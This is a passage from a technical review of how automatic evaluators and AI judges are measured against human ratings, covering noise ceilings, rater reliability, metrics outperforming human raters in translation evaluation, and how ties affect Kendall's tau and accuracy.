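| Typical rater against the raters' average | 0.805 | 0.577 |
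| The two raters against each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Standard scoring model (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, the standard model scores above the agreement between raters but below the kappa expected between a typical rater and the raters' average. If the raters' agreement of 0.501 were the limit, neither model would have room to improve. The stronger models' figures come from slightly different test set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable with the ceilings.

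One study of speaking tests had enough raters to check the formula for a typical rater. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used 140 recordings of spoken English, nearly all by learners, which about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency and other qualities. The average fluency score had a reliability of 0.979, so the ceiling was 0.99. A single rating had a reliability of 0.371. The formula therefore predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between a typical rater's scores and the average scores. The measured mean correlation was 0.62.

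The median rater did better, at 0.73, because some raters who matched the average poorly pulled the mean down. The formula treats all raters as equally accurate, so it describes the mean better than the median.

Uehara's automated scorer combined measures such as pause length with a language model's judgment of fluency. It reached 0.818 on 130 of the recordings, higher than 81% of the raters. The "single-human ceiling" in the title is an average rater's score, which many raters exceeded, and the best reached 0.88. Rater noise can explain almost none of the gap between the scorer and the 0.99 ceiling, so the gap is a real shortcoming of the scorer. With three raters per recording, the ceiling would have been about 0.80, and the same scorer would have reached only about 0.66.

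Small panels can also produce very reliable averages. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of language model responses correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, and the mean of their ratings had a reliability of 0.996. If an AI judge disagrees substantially with scores like these, random rater error is an unlikely explanation.

### Unequal noise and unequal numbers of ratings

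The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. Real datasets often break both assumptions. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes a ceiling that needs neither. For each item i with mᵢ ratings, the variance of those ratings, sᵢ², divided by mᵢ estimates how much error remains in the item's average. Then

ρ-Perfect = √[(V − mean of sᵢ²/mᵢ) / V],

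where V is the variance of the average scores across items.

Suppose half the items have four ratings each, with a variance of 1.2, and the other half have ten ratings each, with a variance of 0.5. The remaining error is 0.30 for the first half and 0.05 for the second, a mean of 0.175. If the average scores have a variance of 0.70, ρ-Perfect is √((0.70 − 0.175)/0.70), or 0.87. Cumlin recommends using at least 50 items and three ratings per item.

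Testing a ceiling directly would require a perfect evaluator, which nobody has. But the square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of ratings from similar people. Cumlin knew of no public dataset with two such rounds, so he divided the raters of four datasets into random halves. He calculated ρ-Perfect from one half and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves.

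| Dataset | What people rated | ρ-Perfect squared | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | Speech quality | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens | Films | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS | Speech quality | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP | Emotional intensity of music | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The estimates were close except for SOMOS, where ρ-Perfect was too low. When Cumlin split each clip's ratings in half instead of splitting the raters, both SOMOS figures were 0.281.

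Two older methods did worse. A standard intraclass correlation put the reliability of MovieLens at 0.898, although the halves correlated at only 0.728, probably because the number of ratings per film ranged from 5 to 583. Another method, common in speech research, repeatedly draws half of the raters at random and measures how well average scores agree. It gave 0.716 for SOMOS, but the actual correlation was 0.297. Cumlin suspects that the averages it compares share some ratings, which would be the same mistake as leaving a rater in the panel they are tested against.

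Cumlin then applied ρ-Perfect to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. The test set, NISQA, has 2,500 clips with five ratings each.

| Clips | Model's correlation | ρ-Perfect | Correlation / ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
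| Short bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

The ratings of clips with bursts of distortion were much less reliable, which accounts for part of the model's low correlation. But even after correction for this unreliability, the model reached only 56% of the ceiling, so its predictions for these clips were also poor.

### When the corrections mislead

All these ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent. Uto warns that if raters share a bias, a scorer that predicts the true score perfectly will fall short of the calculated ceiling. In the earlier translation example, 240 points of variance came from differences that all raters saw and 160 from error. Suppose that 80 of the 240 reflect a shared liking for long translations, which leaves 160 for quality. With three ratings per translation, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.90. An evaluator that measured only quality would reach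 0.74, while one that had also learned the bias could reach the ceiling. A developer who tried to close that gap would be rewarding the evaluator for favoring long translations.

Two panels can each give reliable ratings but measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd workers' average 0.83. If both panels had measured the same quality with independent errors, their averages would have correlated at √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81, but the actual correlation was 0.04.

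An AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, correlated with the experts at 0.57 and with the crowd at 0.03. Correcting for noise raises the first figure to 0.64 and leaves the second at 0.03, so noise does not explain the gap. Crowd ratings depended partly on the article being summarised but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, whereas expert ratings differed clearly between systems. The crowd's scores were therefore of little use for comparing the systems, however reliable they were.

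Narayanan couldn't identify why the panels differed. The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so their errors weren't independent and their reliability may be overstated.

Estimates of reliability are uncertain too, especially when they come from few ratings. If two people rate 100 outputs and the estimated single-rater reliability is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47. The ceiling on an evaluator's correlation with the average of three ratings could then be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.85. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.60 for rater noise would give 0.70 with the higher ceiling and an impossible 1.15 with the lower one.

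A corrected correlation can exceed 1 if chance raised the observed correlation or lowered the estimated reliability. It can also exceed 1 because some measures of reliability tend to be too low. Xiao and colleagues note that Cronbach's alpha, a common measure, is only a lower bound on the true reliability under the usual assumptions. For SOMOS, the ceiling implied by ρ-Perfect was √0.258, or 0.51, while the correlation between halves implied 0.54. An evaluator that reached 0.53 would have a corrected correlation of 1.04 by the first figure and 0.97 by the second.

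A value above 1 can also mean that the evaluator shares the raters' errors, for example because it learned from the same people's ratings. Capping the value at 1 would hide this warning sign. If researchers publish the raw correlation, the estimated reliability and its confidence interval, readers can judge for themselves.

The ceiling also depends on the range of quality in the test set. When the translations in the earlier example were nearly all good, the reliability of a single rating fell from 0.6 to 0.2, which lowers the ceiling from 0.77 to 0.45. A narrow range also makes the evaluator's own errors larger relative to the differences it has to detect. If those errors have a variance of 80, its true correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.58. Correcting for rater noise in the narrow set recovers the 0.58, but it doesn't measure how well the evaluator would do on more varied translations. A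 narrow range of quality may be why both the ceiling and the model's score were lower for clean speech clips in NISQA.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that selecting items because raters disagreed on them automatically lowers the measured agreement between those raters, since their chance errors helped decide which items were selected. A judge that played no part in the selection doesn't suffer the same drop, so it can appear to do better than people. The paper found that even a human judge could gain this false advantage. Removing items on which raters disagree, as in the filtered preference datasets, has the opposite effect.

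### AI judges that change their verdicts

An AI judge's answers can also vary from one run to the next, which lowers its observed score further. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, now outdated OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The order of the responses varied at random, so a preference for one position may explain some of these differences.

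Suppose a judge's majority verdict over repeated runs is always right, but a single run departs from it 13.6% of the time. If each gold label is right with probability 0.84, a single run will match the gold label with probability 0.864 × 0.84 + 0.136 × 0.16, or about 75%, instead of the 84% it would reach if every run gave the majority verdict.

That calculation spreads the changes evenly over all pairs, but in the study they clustered. On 14 pairs, 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. If the unstable pairs are also the ones on which human raters split evenly, the changes barely lower the judge's score, because no judge could predict those labels anyway. The changes do lower the score if people have a clear preference that the judge detects only some of the time. The study had no human labels for these pairs, so we can't tell which case was more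 common.

The judges' scores from 1 to 10 were unstable too. A single score had a reliability of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Their correlations with an average of three human ratings that has a reliability of 0.5625 could therefore be at most 0.57 and 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a perfectly stable judge. Averaging five runs of GPT-4o-mini would raise its limit to about 0.70. Both models would probably be more reliable on more varied responses, where the differences are larger, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good responses, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

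Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output, reduced the share of verdicts that changed to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict also helped. At the normal temperature, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Repetition can't remove a bias that appears in every run, such as scoring long answers too highly.

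If people will run the judge once per item, this instability will affect their results, so the published score should include its effect. Correcting for it is reasonable when the aim is to estimate what the judge could achieve with many runs per item.

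## Evaluators that agree with raters better than other raters do

An evaluator can match gold labels better than a typical rater does and still score below the noise ceiling. Translation metrics now often do this, even when compared with professionals using MQM. The metrics may be more accurate than the raters, but the result could have other explanations.

### Human raters as baselines

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, added human raters to WMT's rankings of metrics. They used one set of MQM ratings as the gold labels and ranked the other human sets alongside the metrics by how well they matched it. Each set combines the work of several raters who divided up the texts, so a person who contributed to both the gold labels and another set could have inflated the agreement between the two. To prevent this, the researchers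 split the raters into groups with no members in common and kept only the segments that every group had rated.

They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. Besides MQM, the human groups used Error Span Annotation (ESA), the professional 0–6 scale, or a 0–100 scale with labelled quality levels. The table shows segment-level accuracy, which is how often an evaluator ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the gold labels, counting ties. BLEURT and XCOMET are learned metrics, like MetricX.

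| Test set | Segments | Other MQM groups | Groups using other protocols | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 681 | 58.9%, 56.8% | 47.0–49.4% | 51.7% (BLEURT) |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 895 | 55.7%, 52.8% | 43.9–47.9% | 50.7% (BLEURT) |
| 2022 English–German | 583 | 61.1%, 55.6% | 46.0% | 59.3% (MetricX-23) |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1,065 | 47.6%, 47.1% | 36.3% | 48.4% (MetricX-23) |
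| 2023 English–German | 145 | 58.4%, 57.7%, 46.7% | 46.7–49.7% | 62.5% (MetricX-23) |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 687 | 52.9%, 51.7% | 39.4% | 54.6% (XCOMET) |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 449 | None | 63.8% | 69.2% (MetricX-24) |

In 2020, both MQM groups beat every metric. In three of the four later sets with MQM groups, the best metric significantly beat all the MQM groups. In all seven sets, the best metric also beat every group that used another protocol. Picking the best of more than 20 metrics gives the metrics an advantage, but in 2023 seven metrics scored above the top MQM group for English–German.

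People did better at system level. The measure there compares the p-values that the evaluator's scores and the gold ratings give for one system beating another. If the gold ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair scores 1 − 0.28, or 0.72. At least one competing MQM group was in the top cluster in all six sets that had such groups, though metrics often shared that cluster. The weakest human result was 66.6%, from the raters who used the 0–100 scale for English–German in 2022. BLEU, a 2002 formula that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, scored about the same.

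Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim human parity, partly because one test set, from 2023, has only 145 segments. On those segments, BLEU shared a system-level cluster with both ESA groups and one MQM group. When the researchers left out those three groups, they could use 376 segments, and BLEU fell to the fifth cluster while the two remaining MQM groups stayed in the first.

The translations may also have been too easy to judge. On the 2024 set, a metric that measures only fluency scored 66.4% at segment level, above the ESA raters' 63.8%. If fluency alone predicts the gold labels that well, the test is weak evidence of whether an evaluator can find mistranslations.

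The segment-level measure also favours evaluators with finely graded scores. When MQM supplied the gold labels in 2024, the ESA raters scored 63.8%. When the researchers swapped the roles of the same two sets of ratings, the MQM raters scored only 34.6%. The measure can treat an evaluator's nearly equal scores as ties, but it can't separate exactly equal scores, which are common in MQM. At system level, the result was 80.1% whichever set supplied the gold labels.

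### What could explain the metrics' lead

At least four explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. They differ in what should happen when the gold labels change.

| Explanation | Gold labels from new raters of the same kind | Gold labels from an independent check of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The metric approximates the average rater | It keeps its lead | It keeps its lead, except where most raters are wrong |
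| It has learned the habits of the particular gold raters | It loses its lead | It loses its lead |
| It shares the blind spots of raters in general | It keeps its lead | Its lead shrinks or reverses |
| It judges better than the raters | It keeps its lead, unless the raters share many errors | Its lead stays or grows |

An evaluator that predicts the average rater has an advantage because it leaves out each person's lapses and private tastes. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare a judge with one rater at a time by measuring which is closer to the remaining raters. They prove that in the extreme case, where the judge always gives the mean of everyone's scores, it is always at least as close as the rater. If three raters score an item 2, 4 and 9, the mean is 5. The rater who gave 4 is a typical distance (root mean square) of 3.8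 from the other two, while the judge is 3.5 away. But the judge's score contains no information beyond the raters' scores, so it misses any error that all three overlook.

The results of Proietti and colleagues fit this explanation. On the 376 English–German segments from 2023, they took the gold labels from each of three MQM groups in turn. MetricX-23 scored 61.7%, 64.6% and 61.3%, while the better of the two remaining groups scored 60.0%, 60.0% and 59.3%. The metric's lead therefore doesn't depend on one group's habits, though it could depend on habits that all three groups share, since they followed the same protocol. The measure also favors finely graded scores, which may account for some of the lead.

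### An evaluator fitted to particular raters

An evaluator can also beat human raters by learning how particular people judge. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, mark translation errors under MQM. They didn't train the model, but before it judged a translation, they showed it errors that the gold rater had marked in other systems' translations of the same text.

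WMT's 2023 translations had three rounds of MQM ratings, and each translation had a different rater in each round. The first round supplied the gold labels. The table shows F1 for the characters marked as errors, with half credit when the severity is wrong.

| Whose marks were compared with the gold marks | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in the second round | 34.9 | 38.7 |
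| Raters in the third round | 38.5 | 39.2 |
| Model shown the gold raters' earlier marks | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Model shown the second-round raters' marks | 30.8 | 38.8 |

The model matched the gold raters much better than their colleagues did when it was given examples from the gold raters, but no better than those colleagues when the examples came from other people. An evaluator can therefore look superhuman merely because its examples came from the same raters whose answers it is tested against.

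The model did more than copy earlier marks. A simple program that marked every earlier error whose wording reappeared in the new translation scored 27.6 and 36.5 on the two language pairs, while the model averaged 51.6. The model's average fell to 27.1 when Finkelstein and colleagues showed it the gold rater's marks on a different text, so it had not picked up a general rating style. It seems to have needed the rater's opinions on the text in question, such as whether a particular rendering of a term counts as an error.

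Ordinary metrics don't have access to the gold raters' ratings of the test texts, so this experiment doesn't explain MetricX-23's lead. But metrics trained on earlier WMT ratings may learn the raters' general habits, which could give them a smaller advantage if some of the same people rate again. Developers can check for this by testing a metric against people whose ratings weren't in its training data.

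### Errors that labels and evaluators share

Random errors in the gold labels lower an evaluator's score, but errors that the evaluator shares raise it. On a pair with two options, the evaluator and the label disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the labels are wrong on a fraction g of pairs, the evaluator on a fraction v, and both on a fraction s, then

agreement = 1 − g − v + 2s.

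If the two error rates stay the same, each additional percentage point of shared error therefore adds two points of agreement. Suppose again that 20% of the gold labels are wrong, so that a careful rater who errs independently on 10% of pairs agrees with them 74% of the time. Suppose also that a metric is wrong on 20% of pairs, and that the metric and the label are both wrong on 15% of all pairs. The metric then agrees with the labels 90% of the time, so it appears more accurate than the rater even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

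If the metric's developers then corrected all the shared mistakes, its true accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, but its agreement with the labels would fall from 90% to 75%. A team that chose the version with the highest agreement would reject the more accurate one.

In WMT's 2020 data, metrics and raters probably both undervalued human translations. Language models can also share errors. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who created the Last Translation Benchmark, warn that a model used as a judge may miss an error for the same reason that another model made it. In one of their examples, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. A judge that also overlooks the word "men's" would approve these translations.

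The benchmark therefore gives the judge a written rule for each of its 3,456 items, such as a warning not to use the feminine form of a word. A judge can apply that rule even if it would have made the mistake itself. Zouhar and colleagues contrast this with a WMT26 item whose marked errors were mostly matters of preference. For that item, a metric gave its highest score, 86%, to the translation that humans scored lowest, at 70%. One item can't show whether the metric or the humans were more reliable in general, and disagreements about preference are poor evidence of who judges better.

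Reference translations are another possible source of shared error, because many metrics use them and some raters have too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined how MQM raters had scored WMT's human references. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the best machine system outranked it in all three pairs. The reference came second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two references for English–German came sixth and ninth of 19. Machines also beat the human reference in most language pairs in WMT25.

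Raters marked at least one error in 87% of the reference segments for Chinese–English in 2023, and in between 19% and 42% of those for the 2024 pairs. Some of these marks may be mistaken or trivial, but a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will sometimes penalise a better translation. A rater who judges by the same reference may penalise it too, and so agree with the metric. MQM raters work from the source text, which reduces this risk.

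Kim and colleagues then tested how damaging the reference affects metric scores. They kept each machine translation unchanged and altered the reference in one of seven ways. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced names, for example turning the painter Vicente Siso into Pablo Picasso. A metric that checks the source text should not score the translation higher because the reference contains the wrong name. XCOMET scored the translation higher in 27% of segments and MetricX-24 in 23%. When the fewest names changed, the figures rose to 38% and 30%.

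These rates may be too high. With swapped names, scores from chrF, a formula that counts shared character sequences, were 43 points higher on average on a 100-point scale. A wrong name in the reference should lower its overlap with a correct translation, so the altered references may have differed from the originals in other ways. Perhaps they were closer to the machine translations, which would have raised the learned metrics' scores too.

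Native speakers who saw the source and both versions of a reference preferred the undamaged one in 99.8% of comparisons and never preferred the damaged one. Attentive raters therefore notice swapped names that the metrics miss, but these misses may have little effect on a metric's measured agreement. If 2% of the pairs in a test set depend on a wrong name and the metric guesses on those, its agreement falls by only about one percentage point. A metric can thus outrank human raters on an ordinary test set while missing rare errors that any of them would notice.

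### Deciding whether a model can replace a rater

Someone who wants to save money on annotation may only need to know whether a model can replace one additional rater. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test checks this with at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, check whether the model or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
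2. Calculate the model's success rate and the rater's.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

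Suppose that, on 100 items, the model is closer to the other raters 20 times, the rater is closer 25 times, and they tie 55 times. Ties count as successes for both, so the model's success rate is 75% and the rater's is 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model beats this rater (p ≈ 0.01 before correction), but with an allowance of 0.1 it doesn't (p ≈ 0.23). A model can therefore pass even if it represents the group slightly worse than each rater does.

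Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. When the prompt included four example answers, two models also passed on a ninth, the SummEval summaries. None passed on MT-Bench. The models passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3 and on almost none when it was below 0.05.

The test treats the other raters as the best available stand-in for the truth, so its result is only as reliable as they are. Weak raters are easier to beat, and Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report how much the raters agreed alongside the result. The test can also mislead when most items have the same label. In SummEval, 89% of the summaries had a majority score of 5 for factual consistency, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight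 to the rarer scores.

The test also needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so the mixed labels must have an alpha reliably above 0.34.

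Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with each model's best prompt. In many of these cases, agreement rose when the model's label replaced a person's. The model may have made fewer careless errors than the person, but a model that makes the same errors as the raters would also raise agreement.

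### Testing for better judgment

Human baselines and replacement tests can show that an evaluator predicts the judgments of a certain kind of rater better than another rater of that kind does. To show that it judges better than people, researchers need labels that don't depend on those people's opinions. Calderon and colleagues adapt their test for this purpose by comparing the model and each rater with known correct answers and setting the allowance to zero. They also prefer counting the people a model beats to comparing averages. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

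Translation has no complete answer key, but researchers can verify particular errors, such as a wrong name or the wrong gender for a nurse. A metric that found more of these errors than professional raters do under normal conditions would be better at that task, but not necessarily at judging style.

Researchers could also check the cases where an evaluator disagrees with the gold labels. When Finkelstein and colleagues gave their model the marks from both the second and third rounds, it found more of the gold errors in Chinese–English translations (54%, up from 41%). But a smaller share of its marks matched the gold ones (30%, down from 37%), and its F1 hardly changed. The researchers suspect that many of the unmatched marks were real errors that the gold raters had missed. This is plausible because MQM raters who reviewed their own work added many marks. Experts could check the unmatched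 marks against the source text without knowing whether a person or a model had made them.

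## Ties and pairs of nearly equal quality

Raters are most likely to put two outputs in the wrong order when the outputs are about equally good. In the earlier example of translation scores, a single score has a typical error of about 13 points, so the difference between two scores has a typical error of 13 × √2, or about 18. If the errors follow a bell curve, single scores put the worse translation first this often:

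| True gap in quality | Wrong order |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 39% |
| 20 points | 13% |
| 40 points | 1% |

In a test set with equal numbers of these three kinds of pair, nearly three quarters of the wrong labels are on the 5-point pairs, where a mistake matters least.

### Better systems produce more ties

MQM raters often give two translations the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, counted these ties in WMT's 2022 data, comparing only translations of the same source segment. Of about 120,000 pairs of English–German translations, 53% were ties, and in three quarters of those ties the raters marked no errors in either translation. Ties made up 42% of pairs for Chinese–English and 44% for English–Russian.

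Ties become more common as systems improve because more translations reach the top score. If two translations each have an independent 60% chance of being error-free, both are error-free 36% of the time. With an 80% chance each, this rises to 64%. Real systems tend to succeed on the same easy sentences, which produces even more ties.

Deutsch and colleagues argue that a tie between MQM scores is more likely to reflect equal quality than a tie between crowd scores, because professionals made the MQM judgments. But MQM ties are still noisy. Suppose two translations are equally good, and a rater marks a trivial error in 20% of such translations. The scores tie in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases, and in the other 32% the gold label wrongly ranks one translation above the other. Raters also overlook errors, so some translations of different quality tie.

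Error-free translations are difficult for automatic evaluators too. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), Agrawal and Farinhas tested whether metrics could identify the translations in which raters had marked no errors. The metrics often over- or underestimated quality.

### Kendall's tau and its variants

The basic formula for Kendall's tau uses only C, the number of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, and D, the number they put in opposite orders. Ties add three more counts: Tₕ for pairs tied only in the human scores, Tₘ for pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and Tₕₘ for pairs tied in both. WMT has used several formulas over the years, which differ mainly in how they handle these counts.

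| Statistic | Formula | WMT years | Effect of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁₀ | (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 2010–12, 2017–20 | Ignores human ties and treats a metric's tie as a wrong order |
| τ₁₃ | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 | Ignores every tie |
| τ₁₄ | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₘ) | 2014–16 | Ignores human ties and gives a metric's tie no credit |
| τ_b | (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₕ)(C + D + Tₘ)) | 2021–22 | Penalises ties that only one side gives |

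None of these formulas includes Tₕₘ, so a metric gets no credit for correctly predicting that two translations are equal. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations whose human scores are h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2]. One metric gives m₁ = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1], and another gives m₂ = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The raters tie six of the 15 pairs.

| Metric | C | D | Tₕ | Tₘ | Tₕₘ | τ_b | τ₁₀ | Pairs right, counting ties |
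|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| m₂ | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 9 of 15 (60%) |

The first metric's only mistake is swapping the last two translations. The second gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that humans scored as tied. Yet the two metrics have almost equal τ_b, and the second has a perfect τ₁₀ of 1.00, the same as a metric that copied the human scores.

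Another weakness of τ_b is that it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, because the formula then divides zero by zero. WMT usually calculated τ_b separately for each source segment and averaged the results, leaving out the undefined segments. A metric could therefore get a higher average by giving equal scores wherever its ranking was uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding the scores of Metric-X, a leading learned metric, into a few equal-width bands. The average correlation rose by a large margin because many of the hardest segments were no longer counted.

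The problem also affected real results without anyone trying to exploit it. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors as MQM raters do, had a τ_b of 0.281 for English–German, compared with 0.270 for Metric-X. But MaTESe's average covered 773 segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296.

### Giving credit for correct ties

The remedy that Deutsch and colleagues propose is to count a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer:

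accuracy = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ).

This is the share of all pairs for which the metric's result (better, worse or equal) matches the raters'. It always has a value, so no segment is excluded.

On its own, however, this formula would be unfair to most learned metrics. Metric-X outputs decimal numbers and tied only 0.7% of the English–German pairs, so it could hardly ever get a human tie right. GEMBA-GPT-4, an AI judge that asks GPT-4 for a score, tied 70% of them. *Tie calibration* therefore gives each metric a threshold, ε, and treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than ε. The procedure is:

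1. List all the pairs and sort them by the gap between the metric's two scores.
2. Start with ε = 0 and calculate the accuracy.
3. Raise ε to the next gap in the list, turn that pair into a tie and recalculate.
4. At the end, keep the ε that gave the highest accuracy.

Here is a small example with six pairs. The metric has the right order in all three pairs where the raters preferred one translation.

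| Gap in metric scores | Raters' verdict | Pairs right if ε equals this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Tie | 4 |
| 0.02 | One better | 3 |
| 0.03 | Tie | 4 |
| 0.04 | Tie | 5 |
| 0.09 | One better | 4 |
| 0.20 | One better | 3 |

With no threshold, the metric gets three pairs right. The best threshold is ε = 0.04, which gains three ties and loses one correct ordering. A real test set has so many pairs that trying every gap takes a lot of computation, but a random tenth of the pairs gave almost the same threshold.

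The choice of statistic moved some evaluators from one end of the ranking to the other. The table gives ranks among 18 English–German evaluators, including a dummy that labels every pair a tie.

| Evaluator | τ_b | τ₁₀ | Accuracy, ε = 0 | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 4th | 1st | 11th (32.5%) | 1st (60.5%) |
| COMET-22 | 5th | 2nd | 12th (32.5%) | 3rd (59.4%) |
| MaTESe | 2nd | 16th | 1st (58.2%) | 4th (58.2%) |
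| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1st | 15th | 3rd (56.7%) | 6th (57.3%) |
| Always a tie | 17th | 18th | 4th (53.4%) | 18th (53.4%) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first, 15th or sixth with the same scores, depending on the formula used to evaluate it. It ranks poorly under τ₁₀ because that formula counts it as a mistake whenever a metric gives equal scores to two outputs that human raters ranked. MaTESe could have raised its τ₁₀ from −0.46 to about 0.15 by breaking its ties at random.

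Without calibration, the dummy evaluator beat all but three of the real ones. With calibration it came last, but the best metric led it by only 7 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs the raters tied.

### An advantage for finely graded scores

Tie calibration chooses the threshold on the same data that it uses to rank the metrics. There is little risk of overfitting, because each metric has only one threshold and the data contain more than 100,000 pairs. The larger problem is that each metric's threshold is chosen using information about how common ties are in the test set, which would not be available in ordinary use.

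A threshold may also fail on new data. Deutsch and colleagues took the best threshold for BLEURT-20 from one year's data and applied it to another's. For English–German, accuracy changed by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not carry over, probably because the share of tied pairs rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022. They still consider the comparison between metrics fair, since every metric has the same advantage.

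Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, object that treating scores within a threshold ε of each other as ties doesn't help all metrics equally. Adjusting ε can give a metric with decimal scores almost any number of ties. But a metric that outputs whole numbers already has many ties, and no threshold can remove them.

To show the effect, Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to the scores of MaTESe and of GEMBA-MQM, an AI judge that lists errors. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair measure should rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals. They then removed tied or untied pairs from WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data to vary the share of human ties. When ties were rare, the noisy copies did much better than the originals. With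 no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second, and GEMBA-MQM itself second to last.

A simple example shows why noise can help. Suppose a metric gives equal scores to 40% of pairs, and raters tie a quarter of those. Leaving all the metric's ties in place gets 10% of all pairs right. Breaking them at random gets 15% right, which is half of the 30% where raters had a preference. Random guesses do better whenever raters tie fewer than a third of the pairs that the metric ties. The noisy copy can produce either result, because a threshold of zero keeps the guesses and a threshold just above the noise restores the ties, while the original metric can only leave these pairs tied.

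WMT's test sets have had between 15% and 53% human ties, so the bias can matter in practice. It can affect human raters too, and may partly explain why MQM raters scored so low against ESA labels in the study by Proietti and colleagues.

Choosing the threshold on separate data doesn't fully solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside a fifth of the test set for this, again varying its share of ties. Metrics with decimal scores did worse when that share was far from the share in the remaining data, so the ranking of metrics depended on how closely the two shares matched. Perrella and colleagues still prefer separate data to calibrating on the test set. They also suggest fixing thresholds in advance, by studying how large a difference in a metric's scores has to be to be meaningful.

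Another limitation is that calibration applies a threshold to the metric's scores but not to the raters' scores. If a rater gives two translations 78 and 80 on a 100-point scale, the formula treats the second as better, even though the same rater might reverse the scores the next day.

### Measures that use the size of the gap

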